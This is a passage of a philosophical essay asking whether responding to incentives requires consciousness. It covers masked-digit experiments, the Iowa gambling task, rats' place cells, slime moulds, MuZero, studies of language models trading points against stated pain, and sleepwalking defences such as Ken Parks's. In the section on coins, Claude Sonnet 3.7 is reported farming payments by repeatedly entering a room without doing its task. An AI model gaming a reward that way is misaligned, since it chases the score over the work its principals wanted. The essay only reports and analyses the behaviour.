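But the explanation assumes that seeing a real river already feels like something. If an animal could see without having any visual experience, its simulated river would resemble its real perception of the river, and by the same reasoning wouldn't feel like anything either. Simulation can therefore explain how experience extends to absent things, but not why there is any experience at all. Simulation may not even be necessary for experience, since Morsella and colleagues describe the creature in the cave as smelling the smoke without being capable of sustained thought.

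Aumann's chess program also tries out moves before making one, and he doesn't think it feels anything. A defender of simulation could reply that the program only calculates positions, whereas the zebra partly re-creates the sight of the lion. That difference is real, but the reply then depends on the simulation's resemblance to perception, and it doesn't explain why perception is felt.

Experience might still make simulation more useful, if an imagined lion keeps the zebra away only because imagining it is frightening. But an unfelt penalty could have the same effect, which is also the objection to the claims about pain. Nobody knows how to test whether the fear itself matters, though researchers can test whether people can work out an action's consequences without being aware of doing so.

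## How much planning and comparing happens without consciousness?

Each step in a plan builds on the result of the previous one. The herder has to work out that the goats will draw the lion away before she can work out that the river will be safe. If people can take single steps without awareness but can't use the result of one in the next, they need awareness for most planning.

### Adding two, then comparing with five

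In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) tested how well people could do one or two simple operations on a masked digit. The digit was 2, 4, 6 or 8, and people had to answer even if they had seen nothing. Depending on the task, they named the digit, added two to it, said whether it was larger or smaller than five, or added two and then compared the result with five. Dehaene's summary of his 2009 lectures, *Psychologie cognitive expérimentale*, reports that people did each single operation much better than chance, although they judged the digit invisible. When they had to add and then compare, their accuracy fell almost to chance.

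The most informative digit is 4. It is smaller than 5, but 4 + 2 is larger, so anyone who skips the addition gets the wrong answer. An 8 gives the same answer with or without the addition. Even when people can see the digit, they chain the two steps imperfectly. Sackur and Dehaene found that the comparison starts before the addition has finished, and that it initially uses the original digit instead of the sum.

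People might fail to chain operations on masked digits because the signal is weak. *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* suggests that a masked digit may never provide enough evidence to complete the first step, so nothing reaches the second. Suppose that a masked digit is strong enough to complete an operation on 20% of trials, and that people guess on the rest. They would get 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60% of simple comparisons right. If the chained task needs two completed operations, both would happen on only 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of trials, and people would be right 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.50 = 52% of the time. An experimenter would need roughly 5,000 trials to distinguish that reliably from guessing. So the brain might be able to chain operations without awareness, even though masked digits are too weak to show it.

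Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, failed to replicate an experiment that had seemed to show something more impressive than chaining. Ric and Muller reported in 2012 that people could follow an instruction they hadn't seen and apply it to digits they hadn't seen. Tal and Mudrik repeated the experiment with 126 people and three times as many trials. The word "add" or "feel" appeared for 30 milliseconds, followed by two digits, such as 2 and 3, for 20 milliseconds. After another 1.2 seconds, people saw a digit or a letter and pressed a key to say which it was. If they had unknowingly added 2 and 3, they should have recognised a 5 faster after "add" than after "feel". They didn't, and the data were about seven times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did.

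Tal and Mudrik then ran a closer copy of the original with another 126 people. The masks worked less well this time, and people who said they had seen nothing still picked the right instruction 58% of the time. Even with this extra visibility, the effect didn't appear. People had to combine the digits, apply the instruction to them and keep the result for more than a second, so Tal and Mudrik can't say which part failed.

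Other work is more favourable to unconscious arithmetic. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* argues that people can combine two unseen numbers when they compare them with five. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* describes a proposal by Dehaene and his colleagues that, in simpler tasks, people consciously prepare a series of processes and then apply it to a hidden digit without awareness. On that view, people might need awareness to set up a new series but not to run it.

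None of this shows that anyone has to feel the intermediate result, because a shared workspace that passes results from one process to another would be enough. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) built a small artificial network of this kind that does addition by repeatedly adding one.

### Holding back an answer and noticing a mistake

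Planning also requires holding back the first thing that comes to mind. *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales* (Dehaene, 2009) describes an experiment by Debner and Jacoby that tests this. A word such as "radish" appears briefly, followed by a mask and then the letters "rad". Participants are asked to complete the letters with any word except the one just shown.

When the word was visible for half a second, people wrongly used it 15% of the time. When the mask followed after 50 milliseconds, they used it 51% of the time, compared with 34% when no such word had appeared. The hidden word therefore made people more likely to give the answer they were supposed to avoid. If they had been fined for using it, they would presumably have paid more in fines than people who had seen no word.

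Correcting a mistake seems to depend on awareness too. In an experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, people had to look away from a target, but their eyes sometimes darted towards it first without their noticing. Dehaene reports that a brain signal associated with errors appeared whether or not they noticed, but they slowed down on the next trial only if they had noticed the mistake. This fits Rolls's proposal that correcting a plan requires thinking about it, although slowing down is much simpler than replacing a step in a plan. Larger mistakes may also be easier to notice and more likely to make people careful, so noticing may not itself cause the slowing.

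### Choosing a car after a word puzzle

Comparing options may be less demanding than chaining steps. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed in 2006 that people make some complex choices better when they don't think about them. People read descriptions of four cars, with either 4 or 12 features per car, and 75% of the best car's features were good. Before choosing, one group thought about the cars for four minutes while the other solved anagrams. With 12 features per car, the group that solved anagrams made better choices. The researchers also surveyed shoppers and found that those who had thought less about complex purchases, such as furniture from IKEA, were happier with them.

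Dehaene objects to calling this unconscious thought, because everyone consciously studied the cars before the anagrams began, and someone solving an anagram can still think about cars now and then. He also mentions work by Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet, which suggests that people chose worse after four minutes of deliberation than when they decided immediately. If so, the anagrams might not have improved people's choices, but only kept them from deliberating and abandoning a good first impression.

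Later studies mostly failed to find the advantage. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker tested 98 students, then combined 17 experiments and found little evidence for it. In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) looked for conditions that would reproduce it and reported further failures. The largest test was *On making the right choice*, in which Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) studied 399 people under conditions that should have favoured the effect and again found no advantage. When they analysed the earlier experiments together, the advantage appeared mainly in the small ones.

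Small experiments can mislead in this way. With 20 people in each group, about half of whom choose the best car, a difference has to be about 31 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 200 in each group, 10 points are enough. If journals publish mainly significant results, the small studies they print will report either very large effects or differences that arose by chance.

But if people choose about equally well after solving anagrams and after deliberating, they may have formed most of their judgement while reading about the options. So the failure to find an advantage from solving anagrams doesn't show that people need to deliberate consciously. Dehaene suggests that people can weigh many features at once by intuition, but need consciousness to do one operation after another. This would explain why someone can prefer a car without being able to list her reasons, but can't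 work out a route by intuition.

To test whether people can use information they were never conscious of, researchers must hide the information itself. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* describes an experiment in which people saw faces paired with well-paid or badly paid occupations. Each pair appeared 12 times for 17 milliseconds, hidden by masks. The article reports that these unseen pairs influenced later decisions together with information learned consciously. This is closer to unconscious comparison than the car experiment, but biasing a decision is much less than choosing the best of four options. The usual doubts about masking also apply.

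### Four decks of cards

In the Iowa gambling task, people repeatedly take a card from one of four decks without being told what each deck pays or loses. Two decks pay $100 per card, but their losses add up to $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 per card, but their losses add up to $250 over ten cards, for a net gain of $250.

Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. Players also began to sweat slightly more before taking a card from a bad deck. The researchers connected this with Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, the hypothesis holds that the brain stores links between situations and bodily reactions, and that these links can guide choices as gut feelings. Patients with damage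 to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes have trouble learning such links.

In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued that the players had known more than Bechara's questions revealed. Bechara and colleagues had asked open questions about what the players knew and felt. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes Maia and McClelland's more detailed questions, which asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average wins, losses and net result. Players who chose well could usually say which decks were better, and players often reported this knowledge before their choices reflected it. The original result therefore gives little support to the idea that people learn to choose well before they know which choices are better.

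But the questions themselves may have made players more aware. Dehaene describes a study by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey that let players bet on each choice instead of explaining it. A player who knows she has chosen well should bet a lot. When nobody asked them questions, players began to choose good decks well before they bet sensibly. When the researchers asked questions, betting improved but choices did not. So both earlier teams could have been right about their own players.

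The same study tested a man with blindsight. He correctly judged whether something had appeared in his blind field on 141 of 200 trials, or about 70%, but only 52% of his bets were good. He often bet little when he was right, so a reward he understood didn't make him use what his visual system had detected when betting.

Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris think caution could explain such bets. Suppose a player can stake 10 or 1 and is right 70% of the time. Staking 10 gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and staking 1 gains 0.4, so she should stake 10 every time, however unsure she feels about a particular answer. People who bet little have misunderstood the game or are reluctant to risk a loss on weak evidence, but they may still be fully aware of that evidence.

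A third experiment from the study is harder to explain by caution. People judged whether strings of letters followed a complicated set of rules that they couldn't state. When they played for real money, they were right 81% of the time, compared with 68% for pretend money, but their betting was no better. So the incentive seems to have improved people's judgements but not their awareness of how good those judgements were. They still knew that money was at stake, and probably concentrated harder because of it. Players in the card game also saw every card, win and loss, so at most they were unaware of what they had learned.

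*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* also questions the bodily half of the theory, and describes the evidence that bodily reactions don't play an important role in producing emotions as overwhelming. If that is right, the players' sweating may have accompanied their evaluation of the decks without contributing to it.

### Rats at a fork in a maze

Rats can't explain their choices or place bets, but researchers can record their brain activity before they choose. The recordings rely on place cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Each of these cells fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. Once researchers know which cell goes with which spot, they can infer a place from which cells are firing.

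Suppose a cell fires 10 times a second on average when a rat is in the left arm of a maze, and once a second when it is elsewhere. In 120 milliseconds, the cell has a 70% chance of firing at least once if the rat is in the left arm, and an 11% chance if it isn't. If the cell fires, the odds that the rat is in the left arm rise about sixfold. If three such cells fire independently, the odds rise more than 200-fold.

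In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish used this method on rats that had stopped at a fork. The rats sometimes looked one way and then the other, as if they couldn't decide. Meanwhile, the cells for the paths ahead fired in sequence, first along one arm and then along the other, although the rat hadn't moved. *The Missing Link Between Memory and Reinforcement Learning* compares these "forward sweeps" to how people use memories to imagine what a choice would lead to.

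Newer recordings show that brain activity carries information about an animal's choice before the animal acts on it. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, 38% of the hippocampal cells and 24% of the prefrontal cells responded differently on left and right routes as rats returned to the centre of the maze. The researchers could predict a rat's choice well above chance while it was still on the stretch that both routes shared. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022) could predict where a rat would go by using its cells' activity in the last five seconds before it entered the arena. In *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) let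 mice choose their own routes to look for water and found that hippocampal activity differed between overlapping routes.

The sweeps are better evidence of simulation than the predictions are. Activity that predicts a left turn may reflect a decision the rat has already made, and it needn't represent the right-hand path. In Johnson and Redish's rats, the cells represented both paths before the rat chose, as we would expect if it were working through the model-based formula one option at a time. To complete the calculation, the rat would also have to estimate the value of what lay at the end of each path, and place cells alone don't show that it did.

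The sweeps support Hesslow's idea that a brain can represent the result of a movement without making the movement. They don't show whether the rat experiences anything like a view of the left arm. Place cells also replay routes during deep sleep, so these sequences can occur without waking deliberation, although some deep sleepers may be having experiences. To find out whether the sweeps depend on experience, researchers would need an independent way to tell when a rat is having one.

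### Sixty today or a hundred next month

Some patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus say they can't picture their own future in any detail. If people compared future rewards by imagining themselves enjoying them, these patients should have trouble choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later.

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. *Subjective Time in Dementia* notes that nearly all adults do this, and other animals do too. A common formula is

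V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay in days, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k measures impatience. Suppose someone can have 60 today or 100 in 30 days. If her k is 0.01, the later reward is worth 100 / 1.3, or about 77, to her now, so she waits. If her k is 0.03, it is worth only 100 / 1.9, or about 53, so she takes the 60.

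Donna Kwan, Carl Craver, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues gave choices of this kind to people with hippocampal amnesia. The patients couldn't imagine detailed future events, but their decisions about the future were relatively intact, according to the summary in *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice*. They must have valued future rewards in some other way, perhaps by drawing on general knowledge about money and time.

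Imagining the future can still change a choice. In a later study, healthy people became more patient when the researchers asked them to imagine spending the future reward, but people with amnesia did not. *Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking (EFT)* reports that the emotional tone of the future events also matters. It is unclear how much people in that study deliberately pictured the events, because nobody told them to or asked them about it afterwards.

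Rats seem to depend more on the hippocampus for such choices. According to *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*, rats with hippocampal damage discount later rewards more steeply than healthy rats do. The patients may have differed because they could read the amounts and delays on offer, while a rat has to remember how long it waited last time.

So people can weigh a future event without mentally rehearsing it. This counts against any theory that says such weighing depends on vivid imagination, but not against the claim that consciousness is necessary, because the patients were awake, understood the offer and thought about it consciously. The choices also didn't require planning, and someone who can compare 60 today with 100 next month may still be unable to plan how to get past a lion.

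### Choosing without a brain

The yellow slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* makes choices without nerve cells. It is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of pulsing tubes. Where it touches good food, the pulses quicken, the tubes thicken and more of the cell flows that way. Light, which harms it, has roughly the opposite effect.

Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds a rich food in bright light and a poorer food in the dark. They adjusted the foods until the slime moulds chose each about equally often. When they added a third, even poorer food in the dark, the slime moulds chose the first dark food more often than the rich one. Shoppers sometimes do the same when a shop adds an unattractive product. Latty and Beekman concluded that slime moulds judge each food against whatever else is available, rather than giving it a fixed value.

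Slime moulds can also do something that looks like planning. They leave a trail of slime and tend to avoid places they have already been, which helps them escape dead ends. When researchers covered the whole surface with slime beforehand, far fewer slime moulds escaped in time. The trail serves as a memory outside the body, so the organism doesn't need to represent a route. This is very different from a rat whose place cells fire in sequence for locations along a path it has not yet entered.

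Some philosophers and biologists think that even single cells feel something. If they are wrong, the slime mould shows that an organism can trade food against danger without feeling anything. That would weaken the evidence that hermit crabs felt pain when they weighed a shock against a good shell. If the biologist therefore raises q, the chance that a crab without feelings would make that trade-off, from 0.1 to 0.5, her confidence that the crabs feel pain should fall from 79% to 44%. She might reasonably raise q by less, because a crab, unlike a slime mould, controls its movements with a nervous system and could be solving the problem differently.

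## Do machines that pursue rewards count against the claim?

Programs that play video games change their behaviour in ways that raise a score, yet hardly anyone thinks they feel anything, whereas biologists can argue about whether a slime mould does. Such programs are therefore the most obvious counterexample to the claim that responding to incentives requires consciousness, and several of the claim's defenders discuss them.

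### From a score to a plan

In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. A program that learns the game by the model-free update shows the second grade of response, the learned habit. It starts with roughly random moves and comes to repeat those that score better than its stored values predicted.

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, also plans. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The second predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a possible move. The third estimates how good a hidden state is and which moves look promising. By using these parts repeatedly, MuZero can follow a line of play without making a move.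 It ran 800 such simulations for each search in board games and 50 in video games. In board games, its only rewards were 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Suppose that eating a nearby dot gives MuZero 1 point and leads to a position worth 5, while turning back gives no points but leads to a position worth 8. Turning back is better, by 8 to 6. If a ghost then reduces the value of turning back to 4, eating the dot is better. This calculation is the model-based formula with only one possible result for each move.

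MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), although only AlphaZero was given the rules. When the researchers replaced MuZero's planning with model-free learning in Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. So a program can benefit from comparing imagined futures. MuZero doesn't need to picture those futures, because its training doesn't require its hidden states to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Hesslow's zebra, by contrast, partly re-creates the sight of the river.

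MuZero also played the video games well with only one simulation per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its first guesses already included the benefits of planning. It resembles Aumann's experienced drivers in this way.

MuZero might not pass the strictest form of the lever test for goal-directed action. It learns to predict rewards from past games, so if dots stopped earning points, it would at first still predict points for them. It would have to eat some before its plans changed, much as Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to taste the sugar water again. But a simpler planner with a table of rewards would change its plans as soon as a programmer edited the table, so machines can reach the third grade.

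### Nothing in it for the program

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry reply that rewards have "zero value" for a program such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. They ask whether you would work for money you could never spend, just to see the number in your account go up. Most people wouldn't, and a program does the equivalent only because somebody designed it to.

One could support this by imagining the rewards for winning and losing swapped. The same program would then learn to pursue defeat just as persistently, so nothing in the program favours winning. However, natural selection gave people many of their tastes, and different selection would have given them different ones. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry would answer that people also experience what they pursue. That may be the right difference, but it doesn't show that the experience makes a reward effective.

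Defenders of the claim also help their critics when they reply that rewards mean nothing to AlphaGo Zero. They grant that the machine feels nothing, which is the hardest thing to show about any machine. If they are right, a reward can change an agent's behaviour without meaning anything to it, since rewards still change how AlphaGo Zero plays.

Moncoucy and colleagues face the same difficulty. They say there is nothing it is like to be an algorithm, and they think a conscious system must be sensitive to its own sensations, not just to the world. A camera, for example, registers light but doesn't evaluate what it records. Yet they also suspect, citing experiments by Skora and colleagues, that even simple learning from rewards depends on experience, and they treat such abilities without experience as merely a logical possibility. But engineers have built actual programs that learn from rewards.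 Moncoucy and colleagues must either say that these programs have a different ability or limit their claim to evolved animals.

The reply therefore changes the claim from "only a conscious agent can respond to incentives" to "only a conscious agent can care about them". The new claim may well be true. But suppose a program charges a car whenever electricity is cheapest. When the power company raises its evening price, the program starts charging at night. The car's owner cares about the bill, but she may be asleep and may never have heard of the new price. The company gets the change it wanted without the program having to care about anything.

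Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry think that caring shows in behaviour. In their view, machines lack a drive of their own, whereas conscious agents explore just to find out what something is like. They mention one attempt to give machines such a drive, Klyubin and colleagues' "empowerment", which makes a program keep as many options open as it can. A robot built this way would leave a dead end for a crossroads even with no reward at either. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry object that without experience it is unclear how to measure the value of information beyond basic exploration. That is a fair criticism of the method. But exploring isn't enough to show that an agent cares, because the robot would still explore without an outside reward.

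### Rewards in training and rewards in a prompt

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can encounter rewards in two different ways. One is during training, when people or other programs may score a model's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal connections to make high-scoring answers more likely. These changes remain after the scoring stops, as a habit can remain after the rewards that formed it stop.

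A reward in a prompt is only a sentence. It influences the answer as part of the text the model is responding to, but doesn't change the model's connections. For example, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes adding a promised tip of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 "for a perfect response", or a remark that there would be no tip.

Even if larger tips produced better answers, that alone would not show that the model was responding to an incentive. The experiment would also need a prompt that promised $1,000 whatever the quality of the answer. If that prompt worked equally well, the mention of money would be causing the improvement. A model might have learned from human writing that large payments are often mentioned alongside careful work.

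### Points against pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) made the penalty depend on the choice. They asked nine language models, all now old, to pick 1, 2 or 3 for that many points, with the goal of getting as many points as possible. Without a penalty, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then told the models that picking 3 would also bring a moment of pain, described either by a number up to 10 or by a phrase from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In other prompts, they promised pleasure for picking 2.

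Four of the nine models made at least one clear trade-off, meaning most of their answers switched once the pain or pleasure was strong enough. On the numerical scale, each extra unit of pain multiplied the odds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick 3 by 0.06, so a 91% chance of picking 3 at one level would fall to about 38% at the next.

But the models didn't behave like people who dreaded pain. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even mild pain. Keeling and colleagues think safety training may explain this. If so, the threat in the prompt triggered a habit that rewards in training had produced. So what looks like the fourth grade of response, to an announced threat, may partly be the second grade of response.

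Later work has found similar oddities. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) repeated the game with a small model, gemma-2-9b-it, which almost never picked 3 when it came with any pain. The model often gave up a point for pleasure described by a number, but mostly ignored pleasure described in words. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) warns that models may rely on the everyday meaning of "pain" and "pleasure" or just compare intensities, and extends the test to rewards and penalties described without those words.

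Keeling and colleagues took the idea from trade-off tests on animals, but they consider the trade-off much weaker evidence of feeling in a language model. A model may represent how strongly pain moves people, and use this to imitate them, without being moved itself. Suppose someone starts out 5% confident that a model has feelings. She thinks a model with feelings would have a 90% chance of making the trade-off, and a model without feelings would have an 80% chance, because it has read so much about people who avoid pain. After seeing the trade-off, her confidence should rise only to 5.6%. Keeling and colleagues conclude that the models are worth investigating, but not that there is yet a realistic case for their sentience.

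The imitation matters less for the question about incentives. The models changed their choices because a penalty depended on those choices, even if they did so by copying people. This can still count as responding to an incentive although no pain followed, since people also give in to empty threats.

### Coins with nothing to buy

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models move around a simulated building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's stated favourite topics. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After four letters, some sessions charged 20 coins to enter the favourite room and 2 to enter the criticism room, from a budget of 200 coins. Other sessions instead paid the model 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20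 for entering the criticism room. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

| Model | Letters from favourite room, no coins | Letters from favourite room, with fees | Average letters read with payments: favourite / criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Tagliabue and Dung think the two Claude 4 models' continued visits to the expensive room suggest a strong preference for it. But the fees were a weak test of that preference, because 200 coins paid for ten entries to the most expensive room, and a model could read as many letters as it liked after each entry. Nobody had told the models what the coins were for, so they also had little reason to save them.

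The payments had a clearer effect. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the criticism room, often without reading anything there, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, the payment for about 58 entries. Opus 4 did this less, and in one session it stopped visiting rooms after writing that it had to resist the temptation to collect coins. The models couldn't spend the coins, so they may have treated "reward" as a hint about what the task was. Still, paying for an action made two of the three models do it much more, which meets the minimum definition of responding to an incentive.

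The models' own reports are little help in deciding whether they cared. Tagliabue and Dung also gave them a wellbeing questionnaire with possible scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when the researchers asked it to put its answers in a block of computer code, though a change of format shouldn't improve wellbeing.

### Buttons that relieve pain

Some researchers now try to change a model's internal state instead of describing a feeling to it. They look for a pattern of activity associated with pain in text, then add it while the model is running. *The Pain Axis* (2026) gave three Qwen 2.5 models a button that was supposed to bring relief. If the pattern works like pain, a model should stop pressing once a real button has brought relief but keep pressing a fake one. This is a better test than a stated penalty because something in the model changes. However, the models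 nearly always answered that an AI feels no pain, so the researchers first trained this answer out of them with 1,684 examples. The paper notes that the retrained models may behave differently from the public versions.

According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), language models do not report pain states that researchers inject. Its tests include a choice between a button that relieves pain and a switch connected to nothing. In the harshest version, pressing the button also permanently deletes the user's poems and photos of their children. Pressing it despite that loss would be striking, but the prompt describes the button as one that "relieves your pain", and those words could influence the choice whatever state the model was in.

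*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a "painkiller test" that avoids this problem. A model would have buttons that change its state, and would have to learn what each one does by pressing it. If the states work as rewards, the model should repeat choices that led to a supposedly good state, and try harder to reach that state from a bad one than from a neutral one. Success would show that the model was responding to its own states and not to a description of them, but it wouldn't show that the states felt like anything.

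### Two ways out

A defender of the claim can deny that any of these machines respond to incentives in the relevant sense, because nothing matters to them. This fits the intuition that a fine can't deter a spreadsheet. But unless she can name something the machines fail to do, "relevant" just means "felt", which makes the claim true by definition but unable to explain behaviour. She also can't infer that a crab feels pain from its responses to shocks, because she has accepted that an agent can respond that way without feeling.

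Alternatively, she can allow that the machines might be conscious. No machine would then be a clear counterexample, but if her evidence of feeling were that something responds to rewards, no machine could ever count against her claim. She would also have to take seriously the possibility that a program with one stored value and one line of arithmetic feels something. If MuZero's −1 for a loss were unpleasant, training such programs would raise a moral question, and its board-game training alone used about two billion sampled positions. Aumann can't give this reply, given his view of silicon chips.

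She could try to combine the two by counting simple learners as unfeeling and only some advanced systems as possibly conscious. Moncoucy and colleagues' requirement that a system be sensitive to its own sensations is one way to draw the line. But the simple learners would still change their behaviour for rewards, so she would have to give up the claim for at least learned habits. If MuZero also counted as unfeeling, she would have to give up the claim for planning too.

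## Are unconscious people excused because threats cannot deter them?

Few people would want to punish someone for what he did while sleepwalking. One possible reason is that punishment would be pointless, because no threat could have stopped him. If that is why courts excuse sleepwalkers, legal practice seems to support the view that incentives work only on conscious agents.

Jeremy Bentham gave the classic version of this argument in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He thought all punishment is an evil, so a legislator should use it only to prevent a greater one. Punishment that cannot prevent the harm is therefore wrong, and Bentham lists six such cases. The law may not have existed at the time of the act, or nobody may have told the offender about it. He may be too young, insane or drunk for the prospect of punishment to influence him. He may not realise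 that the law applies to what he is about to do. He may face something worse if he obeys, such as a threat to his life. Or he may have no control over his body, as when someone pushes his hand.

Bentham uses "unconsciousness" in the fourth case to mean ignorance. The person knows what he is doing but not the circumstances that make it harmful. A nurse who gives an injection without knowing that someone has swapped the vials is unconscious in this sense, although she is awake. Bentham doesn't mention sleep, but a sleepwalker fits best with the insane and the drunk, since Bentham calls drunkenness a temporary insanity.

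Bentham excuses the insane and the very young only because the threat of punishment could not have deterred them. People usually say that they have no "vicious will". In a note to his chapter *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, Bentham answers that this is irrelevant unless it means that the threat could not have influenced them.

### Real sleepwalkers and pretenders

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), that Bentham had shown only that threatening such people is useless, not that punishing them is. Punishing someone whom the threat could not influence may still deter others, including those who would otherwise hope to fake the same excuse. Bentham could not easily reject this, because he writes in another note that setting an example is the most important purpose of punishment when many people are tempted to offend.

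Suppose that five people a year attack someone while sleepwalking, regardless of the law, and that the police catch all of them. Another 20 people would like to attack someone and then claim to have been asleep. Each would gain 30 from the attack and lose 100 if punished, and the police would catch half of them. If the law doesn't excuse sleepwalkers, the expected value of an attack is 30 − 0.5 × 100 = −20, so none of the 20 attack. If the law does excuse sleepwalkers and courts believe 60% of false claims, the chance of punishment falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The expected value is then 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10, so all 20 attack.

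| Law | Attacks by sleepwalkers | Attacks by pretenders | Sleepwalkers punished | Pretenders punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No excuse | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Excuse, courts believe 60% of false claims | 5 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Excuse, courts believe 20% of false claims | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abolishing the excuse doesn't change how real sleepwalkers behave. If courts are easy to fool, abolishing it prevents 20 attacks by pretenders but adds one punishment. If courts believe fewer than 40% of false claims, pretenders are deterred even when the excuse exists, so punishing sleepwalkers prevents no attacks. Whether deterrence supports the excuse therefore depends on how well courts can detect liars, not on what was going on in the sleepwalker's mind.

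Bentham saw part of this problem, since he warned against granting complete immunity on grounds that nobody can verify. He could reply that punishing sleepwalkers would make them and their families suffer, which he counts as a reason against punishment. That might well be reason enough to excuse them if there were only a few pretenders. But with 20 pretenders, he would probably have to punish five people who couldn't help what they did. Most people would object to this even if they accepted the numbers, so they must have some other reason for excusing sleepwalkers. Hart's reason was fairness. He thought people should be liable to punishment only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law.

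The deterrence explanation also fails for some fully conscious people. A fanatic may be so devoted to his cause that no penalty could have stopped him, but hardly anyone thinks this excuses him.

A threat could sometimes have prevented what a sleepwalker did. A man who has attacked someone in his sleep before can lock away the knives and give his car keys to a neighbour, and the fear of punishment might persuade him to do so while he is awake. It wouldn't persuade someone who had no idea that he was dangerous.

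### The case of Ken Parks

Early on 24 May 1987, a Canadian named Ken Parks got up after falling asleep, dressed, and drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents. He assaulted his father-in-law and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. He seemed to notice only there that his hands were badly cut.

King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, explain why his sleepwalking defence was credible. He had a history of disordered sleep, was under extreme stress, remembered only parts of the night, and got on very well with his parents-in-law. The jury acquitted him on the ground of "non-insane automatism", which means roughly that he acted without conscious control and that the cause was not a mental disorder in the legal sense. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. According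 to Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, the reasoning was that a sleepwalker is unaware of his behaviour and cannot control it. This reasoning is much closer to Hart's concern with capacity than to Bentham's concern with threats that have no effect.

Parks must have responded to some of his surroundings, because he kept a car on the road for 23 kilometres. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, suggest that sleepwalkers do such things using overlearned routines. Learning a new skill involves large areas of the cortex, but performing it involves smaller areas once it is familiar. If Shepherd and Levy are right, Parks was using habits he had formed while awake, much like Aumann's experienced drivers, and his drive shows only the second grade of response.

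Nothing suggests that he took account of the consequences of the attack. He had nothing to gain and stood to lose his family and his freedom, and the injuries to his hands didn't stop him. But we can't tell from one night how he would have behaved if the consequences had been different. To find out, a researcher would have to change a reward or penalty and see whether a sleepwalker's behaviour changed.

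As with other deep sleepers, a sleepwalker's indifference to penalties would tell us little about what experience contributes, because much else is missing too. King and Carruthers report that sleepwalking happens in the deepest non-REM sleep. Pathways that control movement are active, but the parts of the frontal lobes that make decisions are largely shut down, and so are most of the networks that evaluate things, though the amygdala can still respond to simple signs of threat. Parks may also have been having experiences, since he remembered some of the night.

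### Influence, understanding and desert

People who say that threats are useless against the unconscious could mean that nothing can influence unconscious agents, that such agents cannot understand a threat, or that they do not deserve punishment. Sleepwalking makes these look like a single claim because all three seem true of a sleepwalker, except that his old habits still influence him. In other cases, some of these claims are true and others are false.

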